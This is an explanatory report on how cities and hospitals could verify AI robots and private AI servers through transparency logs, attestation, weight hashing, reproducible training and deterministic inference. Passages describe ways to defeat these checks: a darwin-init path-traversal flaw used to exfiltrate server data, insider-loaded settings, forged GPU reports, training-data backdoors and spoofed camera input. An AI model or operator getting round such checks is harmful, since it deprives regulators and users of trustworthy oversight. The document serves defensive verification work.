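A custodian has good reason to check the device for tampering, but a robot's operator may be the one tampering with it. The city would therefore have to send its own inspector. Because a dishonest operator could reinstall the approved firmware the night before an inspection, the city would still need remote attestation between visits.

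These protections depend on someone reading the log. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to shop cameras that nobody watches, whose recordings may help explain a theft later but won't stop it. Readers also have to download every entry, because an operator's search service can leave out inconvenient results. A small city could leave this work to a testing laboratory, provided the city knows that the laboratory is reading the log.

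Still, the log makes targeted attacks riskier even if nobody has checked it yet. A maker that logs a special firmware version for one target leaves permanent, signed evidence that someone could examine years later.

### Larger processors and closed firmware

TamaGo now also runs on the 64-bit processors found in PCs, phones and many robots, but it isn't a practical replacement for Linux on a robot's main computer. That computer has to control cameras, radios and often a graphics processor. Companies write the drivers mainly for Linux, and somebody would have to rewrite them all in Go.

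A robot maker could instead put the speed cap on a small separate controller between the main computer and the motors. The controller's program could be about as simple as the Armored Witness applet, so the city could check it thoroughly and accept a weaker check on the large, frequently updated system that plans routes and runs the AI model. This wouldn't work for rules that require understanding the scene, such as stopping for a child.

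The log itself works with any processor. According to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, Google logs the official system images for its Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 6. Each entry contains a version identifier and a hash, but no build recipe like the one for Armored Witness. A phone's owner can therefore check that Google published an image to everybody, but can't learn from the log what source code it came from.

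Robots and drones will often need this weaker check, because chip companies supply some firmware without its source code. For example, NXP's i.MX93, a processor for small industrial devices, contains a separate security unit called the EdgeLock Enclave, whose firmware NXP distributes only as a compiled file. Ezurio's *Nitrogen93 SMARC*, a guide to a computer module with this processor, explains that the main processor's read-only code loads the start-up software in pieces and has the enclave authenticate each one. Even if the city rebuilt the bootloader and everything that runs after it, it would still depend on an enclave whose source code it can't read.

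Logging the hash of a closed-source file shows whether every robot has the same one. A chip company that wanted to attack one city's robots would have to send the same file to all its customers or leave a visible extra entry in the log. But the log wouldn't reveal a back door that was in the file from the start, because every robot would have the same file. Armored Witness still has this problem to a lesser extent, since its log covers all its firmware except the read-only code inside the NXP processor.

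If the maker encrypts the robot's program, the city can't compare the stored file with its own rebuild. Texas Instruments' *System Firmware Authentication and Decryption Requests* describes firmware that can decrypt a program before starting it. For the comparison to work, the maker would have to log the hash of the unencrypted program, and the robot would have to measure the program after decrypting it.

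### Separate controllers and weak connections

Checking a robot's main computer doesn't cover the separate controllers for its motors, battery and radio if they keep their firmware in their own memory.

The i.MX93 has a better arrangement. It has a small second processor core, of the kind that often controls motors, and the program for that core can be part of the start-up software that the enclave authenticates. A robot's main computer could similarly send each controller its program at every start, after checking the program's proof bundle. The controller must then have no other way to load a program, because otherwise an operator with a cable could replace the checked one.

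The proof bundle contains everything the device needs, so a drone can check an update in a field with no signal. The maker can collect the witnesses' signatures in advance and add them to the bundle.

An offline drone can't detect that its firmware is out of date. The version record on Armored Witness prevents a return to an older release, but it doesn't force anyone to install a newer one. An operator who prefers a release with a loophole could keep the drone offline and continue using that release, and every proof would still be valid. The city could require each drone to fetch a recent witnessed checkpoint at least once a week, and to stay on the ground if the log contains a newer release that it hasn't installed. But then anyone who can block the connection for a week can ground the whole fleet.

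## Apple, Confer and private AI services

Unlike a city that licenses robots, a hospital that sends patient records to an AI server can withhold them until the server passes a check. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Confer build this check into the user's device. Private Cloud Compute answers requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal.

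Signal's servers can deliver a message without decrypting it, but an AI service has to decrypt a question on its server so that the model can answer it. The user's privacy therefore depends on what the rest of the server's software does with the unencrypted question.

### Apple's reduced operating system

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, describes servers that use Apple's own chips and run an operating system cut down from iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Technicians get only a fixed set of log entries and performance figures that Apple has reviewed in advance.

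Apple signs a list of the programs that may run on each server. The Secure Enclave, a security processor inside the chip, loads the list at start-up, and nobody can add to it afterwards. The AI model's files have the same protection against tampering as the operating system's. The server encrypts its data disk with a random key and discards the key at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

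This is still a much larger system than EnclaveOS's kernel and single program, because it has to run large language models and share the work among servers.

### From the log to the encrypted request

Apple enters the measurements of every release in a transparency log. When a user asks a question that needs a server, these steps follow:

1. The phone asks for servers, and Apple's load balancer proposes a small group.
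2. The phone checks each server's certificate, and checks that the measurements in its signed report match a release in the log.
3. The phone encrypts the question with a new key, then encrypts that key separately for each server that passed.
4. A relay that another company runs forwards the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. One of the servers decrypts the question, answers it and deletes it.

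If somebody starts an altered image on a server, its measurement isn't in the log, so the phone never gives that server the key.

Encrypting each question for only a small group of servers limits the harm if an attacker forges a report. Suppose the service has 10,000 servers and the phone encrypts each question for 30 of them. An attacker who controls one server can read a given question only if that server is among the 30, which happens 0.3% of the time. The load balancer can't identify the user, so it can't steer one person's questions to the attacker's server.

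A phone accepts a release once it is in the log, but Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish the image, or less if the related software updates come out sooner. A harmful release could therefore process users' requests for almost three months before outsiders could examine it, though its log entry would remain as evidence.

### Inspecting a binary and rebuilding it

Apple publishes the full system image of every release for inspection. For the first time on any Apple platform, the image includes the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware in unencrypted form. Anyone can measure the image and compare the result with the log:

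`reported measurement = logged measurement = measure(published image)`

A rebuild would establish one more thing:

`published image = build(published source)`

Outsiders can't check this second equation, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the main published parts: the code that makes and checks the servers' signed reports, the program on the user's device that rejects unlogged servers, the filter for outgoing log entries, and the research tools. Apple provides it under a limited-use licence so that researchers can analyse it.

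For everything else, researchers have to read machine code, which has no comments and few meaningful names.

An advantage of inspection over rebuilding is that it examines the file that runs. A patient inspector might therefore find a back door that a rebuild with the same compiler would miss, such as one inserted by a corrupted compiler in Thompson's attack. Rebuilding still seems the better basis for approving software, because far more people can review source code than machine code, and they can do it much faster.

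Apple tries to make inspection easier with a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified release in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can send questions to demonstration models, change the software and see the effects. Apple also offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws, which gives skilled people a reason to look for them that many open-source projects can't offer.

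### Faults that came in through the configuration

Drinor, a researcher at the security company Sentry, used this environment to find a flaw in darwin-init, the first program that runs on a server after the kernel starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that darwin-init downloads bundles of software and unpacks them with full administrator rights. Darwin-init added each file's name to the target folder's path without checking for "..", which means the folder above. If the target folder were /var/tmp/unpack, for example, a file named ../../settings would end up in /var.

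Two checks could have stopped this. One was a function for validating the bundles' configuration, but it was empty in the published source code. The other compared each bundle with an expected hash, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out. Drinor used the flaw to send a server's activity data, including data about AI requests, to another machine.

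Apple paid Drinor $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, lists it as fixed in release 5E290.3 and rates its severity as medium (6.5 out of 10). According to the record, an attacker would need a privileged position on the network. Most strangers wouldn't have one, but data centre staff may well, and the design is supposed to keep them out too. A server with the flaw could still pass the phone's check, because the flaw was in Apple's own published software.

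Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports a related fault in a similar service from Meta. The server loaded settings files after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the system load a malicious library capable of recording users' messages. Both the signed report and a rebuild of the image would still have matched.

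### Confer's path from build to client

Confer promises that people can rebuild its software from source, which Apple doesn't offer. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* describes Confer as an open-source project that encrypts conversations with a key made and kept on the user's device. People with enough technical knowledge can check the server's code.

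openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of the project's build files, sets out the path from build to client:

1. Nix provides the build environment, and mkosi assembles a system from Ubuntu 24.04, NVIDIA's drivers, a program called vLLM that runs language models, and the Java software that Confer's proxy needs.
2. The build produces four files: the kernel, the initrd, the disk image and the kernel's command line.
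3. The command line contains the root hash of the disk's dm-verity tree.
4. When the server starts, the trusted execution environment (TEE) measures the command line. The measurement therefore covers every file on the system disk.
5. The user's client compares the server's measurements with a signed list in a transparency log, and trusts the server only if they match.
6. Outsiders can rebuild the versions in the log and compare the results with the signed measurements.

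No outsider seems to have published a successful rebuild, so the last step is promised but not yet demonstrated. The low success rate in the survey by Wilde and colleagues is a reason for caution.

Even a match wouldn't connect all the software in Confer's image to its source code, though Confer's description of the image as "fully reproducible" might suggest otherwise. Ubuntu's developers have already compiled the packages that mkosi installs, and NVIDIA supplies much of its software only as compiled files. Flashbots' users can look up each Debian package on reproduce.debian.net, but that service doesn't cover the packages that Ubuntu compiles.

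The hospital could test the claim itself with Nix and two commands. It would learn most from rebuilding a version several months old, because the rebuild will no longer match if the recipe installs whatever packages are current.

The image description also doesn't list the AI model's weights. If Confer keeps the weights on a separate disk, the measured software has to check them when it loads them.

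Confer's technology may soon reach far more people. In *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Muffett quotes Marlinspike's plan to build the technology into Meta AI while Confer stays independent. The fault in WhatsApp's service shows why outsiders would need to check Meta's version separately, including any settings it loads.

### How a graphics processor joins the chain

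Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do the arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors. A GPU has its own memory and firmware, which a virtual machine's measurement doesn't cover. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference describes one design in which the GPU has its own TEE features and another in which the main processor's enclave acts as a bridge to a GPU without them.

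Each of NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs holds a private key that NVIDIA has certified. On request, the GPU uses this key to sign a report containing a nonce and hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier then compares the hashes with values that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA keeps the firmware's source code secret, so a match shows only that the GPU is running a version that NVIDIA released.

A genuine report also doesn't show which machine the GPU is in. An operator could process the hospital's records on an unprotected GPU and forward the nonce to a genuine one elsewhere. Software inside the virtual machine has to make the connection, and one sound way to do it is this:

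1. The driver in the virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to the GPU, which proves its identity with its certified key.
2. The software asks that same GPU for a signed report and checks it.
3. If the report is good, the software makes a new pair of keys and asks the main processor to sign a report that includes the public key.
4. The hospital's device checks the processor's report and encrypts the records with the public key.

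The measurement in the processor's report identifies software that would have stopped at step 2 without a genuine GPU, so the hospital can conclude that the machine holding the private key is connected to one. The processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, so the host computer that carries it between them cannot read it.

All this depends on the main processor. An attacker who has extracted that processor's signing key can sign a report for a virtual machine that doesn't exist and attach a genuine GPU's report to it.

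Many services expose only part of this evidence. *Is private inference real yet?* is a public register that automatically tests several private AI services every day, though not Apple's or Confer's. In May 2026, it confirmed a GPU report for nine of the 22 entries it listed. Some of the others failed for ordinary reasons, such as a server that didn't answer. The nine confirmations are less certain than they look, because the register relied on a tool from the company Phala that read the results from NVIDIA's and Intel's checking services without verifying the signatures on them.

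The register also records a service with accurate reports but unsafe software. Several models available through the provider RedPill ran on a development image that included a remote-login program, and a start-up script installed a login key that the operator supplied. The hardware had measured the script, so the signed report described the system correctly, but the operator could still log in with full rights.

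### NVRC

The program that prepares a GPU runs early and with full privileges, so it is worth keeping small. NVIDIA's *NVRC* is a minimal start-up program that does this job in short-lived virtual machines under Kata Containers, a system that runs containers inside virtual machines. The kernel starts NVRC before any other program. NVRC then sets up the GPU's drivers and hardware, starts NVIDIA's management programs, and hands over to Kata's agent, which manages the user's container.

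If the GPU setup fails, NVRC switches the machine off. An ordinary start-up program might try to recover by continuing without the GPU or opening a repair console. A reviewer would then have to work out what an attacker could do in each of those states. NVRC has no recovery mechanisms to review. A small fault therefore stops the whole machine, but this matters little when the operator can start another.

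According to NVIDIA's *Early Access*, a guide to running confidential containers on GPUs, the confidential virtual machine boots from a Kata kernel and an NVIDIA initrd, and NVRC runs early in the boot process. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* explains how the developers build the initrd, a small file system. They first assemble a full Ubuntu system, in which they compile and sign NVIDIA's kernel modules. They then copy only the files they need into a new, empty file system.

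This makes the image smaller but doesn't make it reproducible. The Ubuntu packages in the first stage need fixed versions. A rebuilder also has to copy in published signatures for the kernel modules, as with Debian's kernel.

### Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would run in Google's cloud as well as on Apple's own servers. The Google servers combine NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. They handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and requests in which the AI model uses other software.

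The move partly answers an objection from Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), which argued that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys. Apple made the chips, wrote the software and certified the reports, so the reports were weak evidence for anyone who distrusted Apple. On Google's servers, any component that could leak user data if compromised must have at least two roots of trust from independent companies. Distrust recommends the same approach for EnclaveOS.

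Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the service. Without this list, an attacker could buy a server with the same kind of processor, extract its signing key, and pose as part of the service. The list should prevent this if Apple's devices accept only the machines on it, but it doesn't help if the attacker extracts a key from a listed machine.

TDX is meant to let customers use a machine without trusting its host system, but Apple doesn't rely on this alone, partly because of side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and promises to publish all binaries for inspection.

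Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the host. Outsiders could in principle rebuild this software, which would be a clear advance on Apple's original servers, but they would still need complete build instructions and a reference measurement for it.

Apple said it would gradually introduce the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the first users may have had less protection than the design describes. It also promised research tools, access to live servers in a research mode, and an updated security guide later in the year.

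### What users still take on trust

| | Apple's servers | Apple's service on Google's servers | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could forge a report | Apple | Two companies together, for parts that could leak data | Makers of the server's security hardware |
| How outsiders check the image | Inspect the compiled files | Inspect the compiled files and read the host's source code | Rebuild the image, though nobody seems to have confirmed a match |
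| Code that stays secret | Most of the operating system's source code | Apple's unpublished source code and the GPU's firmware | The GPU's firmware and NVIDIA's closed software |
| Who supplies the program that checks the server | Apple | Apple | Confer |

Users of all three also depend on the hardware staying secure. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports confidential computing, argues that the technology's roots of trust have a limited life because the list of known flaws grows every year. A client therefore has to reject reports from processors with outdated firmware, even if the software measurement is correct.

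Apple commissions audits of some things that users can't check. According to Apple, quarterly reports cover how it sets up its servers, keeps verifying them and protects the information on them. The reports don't evaluate its AI services. EY (2026) judged the controls effective for the year to April 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google's cloud. EY didn't examine the three outside companies that provide physical security at some sites. It wrote the report for Apple, Apple's enterprise customers and certain security researchers, and says other readers should not rely on it.

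The last row of the table matters most to a user who distrusts the service, because a client that skips checking the server makes every other protection useless. Apple publishes source code for the program that checks its servers, but an iPhone's owner can't rebuild iOS to confirm that the phone contains that program. Confer could also send out a client that skips the check. But because Confer is open source, a hospital with skilled staff could probably build its own client that accepts only measurements the hospital has reproduced.

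## EigenAI and the check on the model itself

A hospital that has rebuilt every program on an AI server still has to find out which model the server runs. The city has the same problem with the delivery robots. Their control program feeds camera images to an AI model and carries out the actions the model outputs, which depend mostly on the model's weights. The maker could publish the program, let the city rebuild it, and then supply either weights that make the robots wait for pedestrians at crossings or weights that make them push past, and the program's measurement would be the same.

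### Hashing the weights

Anyone can hash a weight file like any other file. A model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 GB, and SHA-256 reduces it to 32 bytes. The measured program can check this hash or add it to a register. In the toy example, the robot's register holds 44 once the program has started. If the approved weights hash to 21, adding that hash to the register gives 73 (10 × 44 + 21 = 461). Altered weights that hash to 22 would give 74.

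The program has to hash the bytes it loads, because an operator could otherwise swap the file after it was checked and before it was loaded. The hash also has to cover the smaller files that affect the model's behaviour, such as the settings for choosing among possible outputs and any add-on weights. A copy compressed to fit a cheaper chip has a different hash and may behave differently, so the city would have to approve it separately.

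People can trace a program's hash to source code that others have read, but a weight file's hash identifies only billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as instructions. The nearest thing to source code is the training data, together with the training program and its settings. Few makers publish all of these, and the data is too long for a person to read. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,300 years to read the 400 billion tokens used for one small model described below, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

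The hash is still useful because it ties test results to a particular model. If a laboratory tests the weights that hash to 21 and the robot's signed report contains 73, the results apply to the model on that robot. An inspector would rely on the same link to check that an approved model is installed in a weapon.

### Why retraining gives different weights

The city checks compiled code by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Even if the maker published the model's data, program and settings, retraining the model would rarely produce a matching hash because of the way computers round numbers.

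In single precision, a common format with 32 bits per number, a computer keeps only about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000 it can store only every eighth whole number. The order of additions then matters:

`(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1`

`100,000,000 + (-100,000,000 + 1) = 0`

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be -99,999,999, but the computer rounds it to -100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

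Training takes thousands of steps, and each step adjusts the weights left by the one before. Every step adds up a huge number of values on many processors at once. If the order of addition changes, a few weights end up slightly different, and later steps build on the difference. Fixing the "seed", the starting number for the random generator, makes the random choices repeat but doesn't fix the order of addition. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* therefore treats seeded training and bit-for-bit identical training as two separate goals.

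The appendix of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two training runs that began with the same model, seed and division of work among GPUs but soon diverged. Their measured error was identical for the first two steps and differed from the third step onward.

Exact repeats on matching hardware are easier. In 2023, Hall, Zhou and Liang released *Levanter*, training software that always gives the same result for the same configuration, even after an interruption. *eTracer* (2026) reports identical final weights from repeated small-scale runs on one type of NVIDIA GPU with fixed software versions. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found that its training software's deterministic mode did not slow training at small scale. The weights also changed differently during training in that mode than in the default mode, so a city would have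 to know which mode the maker had used.

Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, retrained a fully open model on different hardware, Google's AI chips, and matched the original's results on data that neither model had trained on. This is good evidence that the training recipe produces a model of that quality, but weak evidence against a back door, which might not affect those results at all.

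### Open-1B

The company Gensyn has gone further and made training repeat exactly on different kinds of hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens in just under 28 days with 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

Gensyn's library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes the other processors do this too. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training data doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work.

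The run had 80,957 steps, and Gensyn published a hash for every step. An auditor can replay one step on a single computer, such as a PC or Mac, and check the result against the published hash. At the speed Gensyn measured on an eight-GPU machine, replaying the whole run on one H100 would take roughly two and a half years, so Gensyn wants many auditors to share the steps.

Auditors would have to check nearly all of the training steps. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of training data can be enough to plant a back door. If an attacker needed only one step to plant it, auditors who checked 1,000 steps at random would have a 1.2% chance of picking that step.

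RepOps is also proprietary, and every auditor depends on it. A back door in RepOps could produce the same corrupted result on every machine, much as a back door in a shared compiler can. A second library, written independently to the same arithmetic rules, would be a useful check.

Exact repeatability made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software on the same machines. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and Open-1B has a lower average score (25.4 against 31.9). A fivefold slowdown would be very expensive for the much larger models that companies sell. Even with a complete audit, the city would know only what went into the model, not how it behaves on a pavement.

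### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a score. Software often picks at random among the high-scoring tokens, but it can instead always take the highest-scoring one. The same question should then get the same answer every time, yet users of AI services often see different answers.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt mainly to changes in server load, according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes from it. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up its sums, so an answer can depend on how many other people send requests at the same moment. The paper also shows that a popular explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers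 in a different order each time, is incomplete, since a GPU can repeat the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get identical bits.

Take four numbers: 100,000,000, then 1, then -100,000,000, then 1. The exact total is 2, but single precision can give three different results:

| How the software splits the sum | Partial sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One core adds from left to right | 100,000,000, then 0 | 1 |
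| Two cores take half the numbers each | 100,000,000 and -100,000,000 | 0 |
| Two cores take every other number | 0 and 2 | 2 |

The differences in a real model are usually tiny. But if "brake" and "steer left" have almost the same score, even a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything it generates afterwards builds on that output.

The number of GPUs that share a model also affects how they split the sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) calls this one of the most critical unsolved causes of nondeterminism. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software produced different outputs on different types of GPU, even when the software always picked the highest-scoring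 token.

One remedy is to write the GPU's small calculation programs, called kernels, so that they split sums the same way whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's kernels gave 1,000 identical outputs from an 8-billion-weight model but reduced its speed by about 61.5%. Another team later lowered that loss to about 34%.

Whole numbers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) spread a large model over several machines and got the same bits as on one machine. The method still needs a fixed batching schedule, and it isn't faster than ordinary arithmetic.

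AI companies now want exact repeatability for their own reasons, and verifiers may benefit from the resulting work. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the weights. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, found that small mismatches between the two could ruin training. In one run, accuracy on a mathematics contest fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. Making both programs add numbers in the same order can reduce training speed by up to 91%. Zhu and colleagues instead divided the work so that most sums stay on one GPU and used whole numbers for the rest, which kept the time per step within 4% of normal. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, report an exact match on Google's chips.

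### How EigenAI checks an answer

EigenAI, which Eigen Labs described in February 2026, uses exact repeatability to settle disputes about what a model answered. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, explain the procedure:

1. The user signs a request that specifies the model, the software image, the type of GPU, the driver version, the rules for choosing tokens and the random seed.
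2. The operator runs the model and signs a receipt with the hashes of the request and the answer.
3. The operator encrypts the request and answer and puts them in a public store with the receipt.
4. For a fixed period, anyone can challenge the answer. A committee then decrypts the record inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), runs the request again and compares the two answers byte by byte.
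5. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee report a match, the operator loses a deposit.

All machines that handle a request must have the same type of GPU. EigenAI builds on llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, and adds kernels that combine partial sums in a fixed tree. Some calculations still use NVIDIA's closed-source math library in its deterministic mode. Faulty memory also caused differences during testing, so operators have to turn on error correction.

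The team ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two H100 machines and hashed each prompt together with the model's scores and output:

| Comparison | Matching results |
|---|---|
| Same machine | 100% |
| Different number of GPUs of the same type | 100% |
| Two machines with the same type of GPU | 100% |
| Batch size up to 20% larger or smaller | 100% |
| An older A100 GPU against an H100 | 0% |

All 10,000 runs on the H100 machines matched. If the runs were independent, the true mismatch rate is probably below 0.03%. Two machines are a small sample, though, and the load on a busy server varies by far more than 20%.

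EigenAI's complete system was only 1.8% slower than the ordinary version. This isn't directly comparable with the 61.5% slowdown for Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, because many of llama.cpp's calculations were already repeatable and EigenAI's speed test used a fixed batch of eight requests.

The deposit deters cheating only if challenges are frequent enough. Suppose an operator gains $1,000 from a false answer and loses $9,000 if the committee rejects it. By Alves and colleagues' formula, cheating loses money on average once the chance of a challenge exceeds 10%, because at 10% the expected gain (0.9 × $1,000) equals the expected loss (0.1 × $9,000). That may be enough for a trading program, but if a robot hits a pedestrian, taking the operator's deposit doesn't undo the injury.

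The check also depends on how many committee members are honest. One honest member can detect a false answer but can't overturn it alone. On a committee of nine, six dishonest members could approve a false answer, and four could make an honest operator lose its deposit.

Privacy is less clear. Alves and colleagues say the operator never sees the unencrypted text, but in their procedure the operator runs the model before encrypting the request and answer. Unless that run also takes place in a TEE, the operator could read both.

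A robot that runs its own model would in some ways be easier to check than a shared server, because it has one known type of chip and doesn't batch its requests with those of other users. To check the robot, the city's laboratory would need the same type of chip and a copy of the weights, which the maker may want to keep secret.

### Which checks need repeatable answers

A paper from March 2026 claims that every trust property of an AI system needs deterministic inference, meaning that the model gives identical output whenever it runs on the same input. The claim is too broad:

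| What the city wants to know | Evidence | Needs identical output? |
|---|---|---|
| Which program started? | Signed measurement and a rebuild | No |
| Which weights did it load? | Hash of the weights | No |
| How often does the model break a rule? | Many test runs | No |
| Did these weights produce this past action? | Re-running the model for an exact match | Yes |

The first row depends on a repeatable build, which is the other sense of "deterministic".

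Many properties that people want from AI are statistical. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) argues that AI shifts attention from predictable systems to probabilistic ones, and lists equal treatment of groups on average as one idea of fairness. A tester can measure such an average even if individual answers vary. Suppose the city allows a robot to miss a pedestrian at no more than one crossing in 1,000. If the robot passes 3,000 independent, realistic tests without a miss, the city can be about 95% confident that the robot meets the limit.

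Variation makes testing harder. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) found that results were often skewed, with extreme values, so an average from a few runs can hide rare bad ones. But removing the variation doesn't make a model safe. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that people may be slower to notice a mistake that happens every time, and that an attack that works every time is more useful to an attacker.

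The claim holds for exact checks of past outputs. If honest re-runs can differ, a mismatch doesn't prove that anybody cheated. A verifier could accept small differences in the scores, but an operator who knows the limit could look for a different action that stays within it. Alves and colleagues also object that comparing several varying copies can miss rare, deliberate deviations.

A TEE can also provide evidence about past outputs, without a re-run, by signing each answer together with the hashes of the input, program and weights. This doesn't require repeatable arithmetic, but the city then has to trust the chip's maker and the secrecy of its signing key.

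### What the robot sees and remembers

Checking the hashes of the program and weights doesn't verify the information the model receives while it runs. An operator could cover the robot's camera or feed it recorded images. The robot would act on wrong or missing information about the street, and both hashes would still match.

Written instructions, or prompts, can change a model's behaviour almost as much as changing its weights. A model told to "deliver as quickly as possible" may make a different decision at a crossing from one told to "always give way". The maker can treat prompts like the planning program's settings, putting fixed prompts in the measured image and recording a hash for the rest.

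Memory is harder to check. Some AI agents save notes about earlier tasks and read them later, so two robots that started out identical may behave differently after a month. Because the robots' notes are supposed to differ, the city can't check them against one approved hash.

A robot may also fetch instructions from the planning server, a website or another program. EigenAI's requests can include a hash that covers documents and the results of calls to outside services. The hash can be used to confirm what the model received, but not that the information was correct. Alves and colleagues list such calls as an open problem and plan to add signed records of them.

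To re-run the model exactly after an accident, the city would need all of these inputs and the random seed. The measured program could hash each input as it arrives, fold the hash into a running value as a TPM register does, and send the latest value to the city every minute. The operator then couldn't change older entries without being noticed. The log would also have to record which camera image the model used for each decision, because cameras and models often run at different speeds.

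Such a log records the camera's output, which may not show what was in the street. If somebody had taped a photograph of an empty pavement over the lens, the log would contain the photograph and the re-run would still match. The city would need other evidence, such as a second sensor or a witness, to discover this.

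## Cars and aircraft under existing software rules

Governments already check the software of some machines that can kill people. Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union or Japan, an authority must approve it, usually after a testing organisation (a "technical service") examines a sample vehicle. The approval covers every vehicle of that type. This suited cars that left the factory in their final form, but manufacturers now want to update cars over the air throughout their working life. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) says they also want to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road.

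*UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) entered into force in January 2021 and is meant to keep such cars within their approval. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and tractors. The city's delivery robots probably fall outside it, but the city could borrow its methods.

### The number and the register

The regulation relies on the RX Software Identification Number, or RXSWIN. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original text, defines it as an identifier that the manufacturer chooses to represent the software relevant to one approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation concerned. In an example from UL Solutions, a testing company, the identifier for steering, which Regulation No. 79 covers, would start with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's own code for that version of the software.

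For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer has to keep a register of all the relevant software before and after every update. The register includes version numbers and "integrity validation data", which may be checksums or hashes. Here is an invented register for an automated lane-keeping function, which Regulation No. 157 covers:

| Software | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Version 3.1, hash 12 | Version 3.1, hash 12 |
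| Driving decisions | Version 5.4, hash 34 | Version 5.5, hash 38 |
| Brake controller | Version 2.0, hash 56 | Version 2.0, hash 56 |
| RXSWIN | RX157-07 | RX157-08 |

This resembles the list of reference values that a verifier needs, but a checksum is much weaker than a cryptographic hash. It catches accidental damage, but someone who changes the file deliberately can keep the checksum the same. The robot's control program in the earlier example was a file of four numbers: 20, 7, 18 and 31. A simple checksum adds them up to 76. Somebody who changes the 20 to 22 can keep that total by changing the 7 to 5.

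The RXSWIN can also stay the same when the software changes. The manufacturer needs a new RXSWIN only if the change leads to a new or extended approval. Suppose the carmaker later fixes a small fault in the camera software and decides the fix doesn't affect the approval. The register gets a new entry, version 3.2 with the hash 19, but the car still reports RX157-08, which now stands for two different sets of files. UL Solutions recommends a unique number for every software version, which is stricter than the regulation.

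An inspector reads the RXSWIN through the OBD port, the socket that mechanics use to diagnose faults. A manufacturer may leave RXSWINs off the vehicle, but it must then declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approvals. The inspector then reads the software versions through the port instead.

The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, and counts a change of settings as an update. An AI model's weights are digital data, so they seem to belong in the register too.

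### One update from approval to installation

Suppose version 5.5 makes the car brake earlier for stationary traffic. The update goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects an approved system, changes a function, or makes earlier test results out of date.
2. It does, so the manufacturer asks the authority to extend the lane-keeping approval. The authority can accept that the car still complies, or ask the technical service for another test report.
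3. The manufacturer assigns the number RX157-08 and records the new version and its hash.
4. The manufacturer lists the cars that should get the update, and checks that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software.
5. The owner learns what the update is for, what it changes and how long it takes. The car installs it only with enough battery power and in a safe state. If the installation fails, the car restores the old version or enters a safe state.
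6. The owner learns whether the update succeeded, and the OBD port now gives RX157-08.

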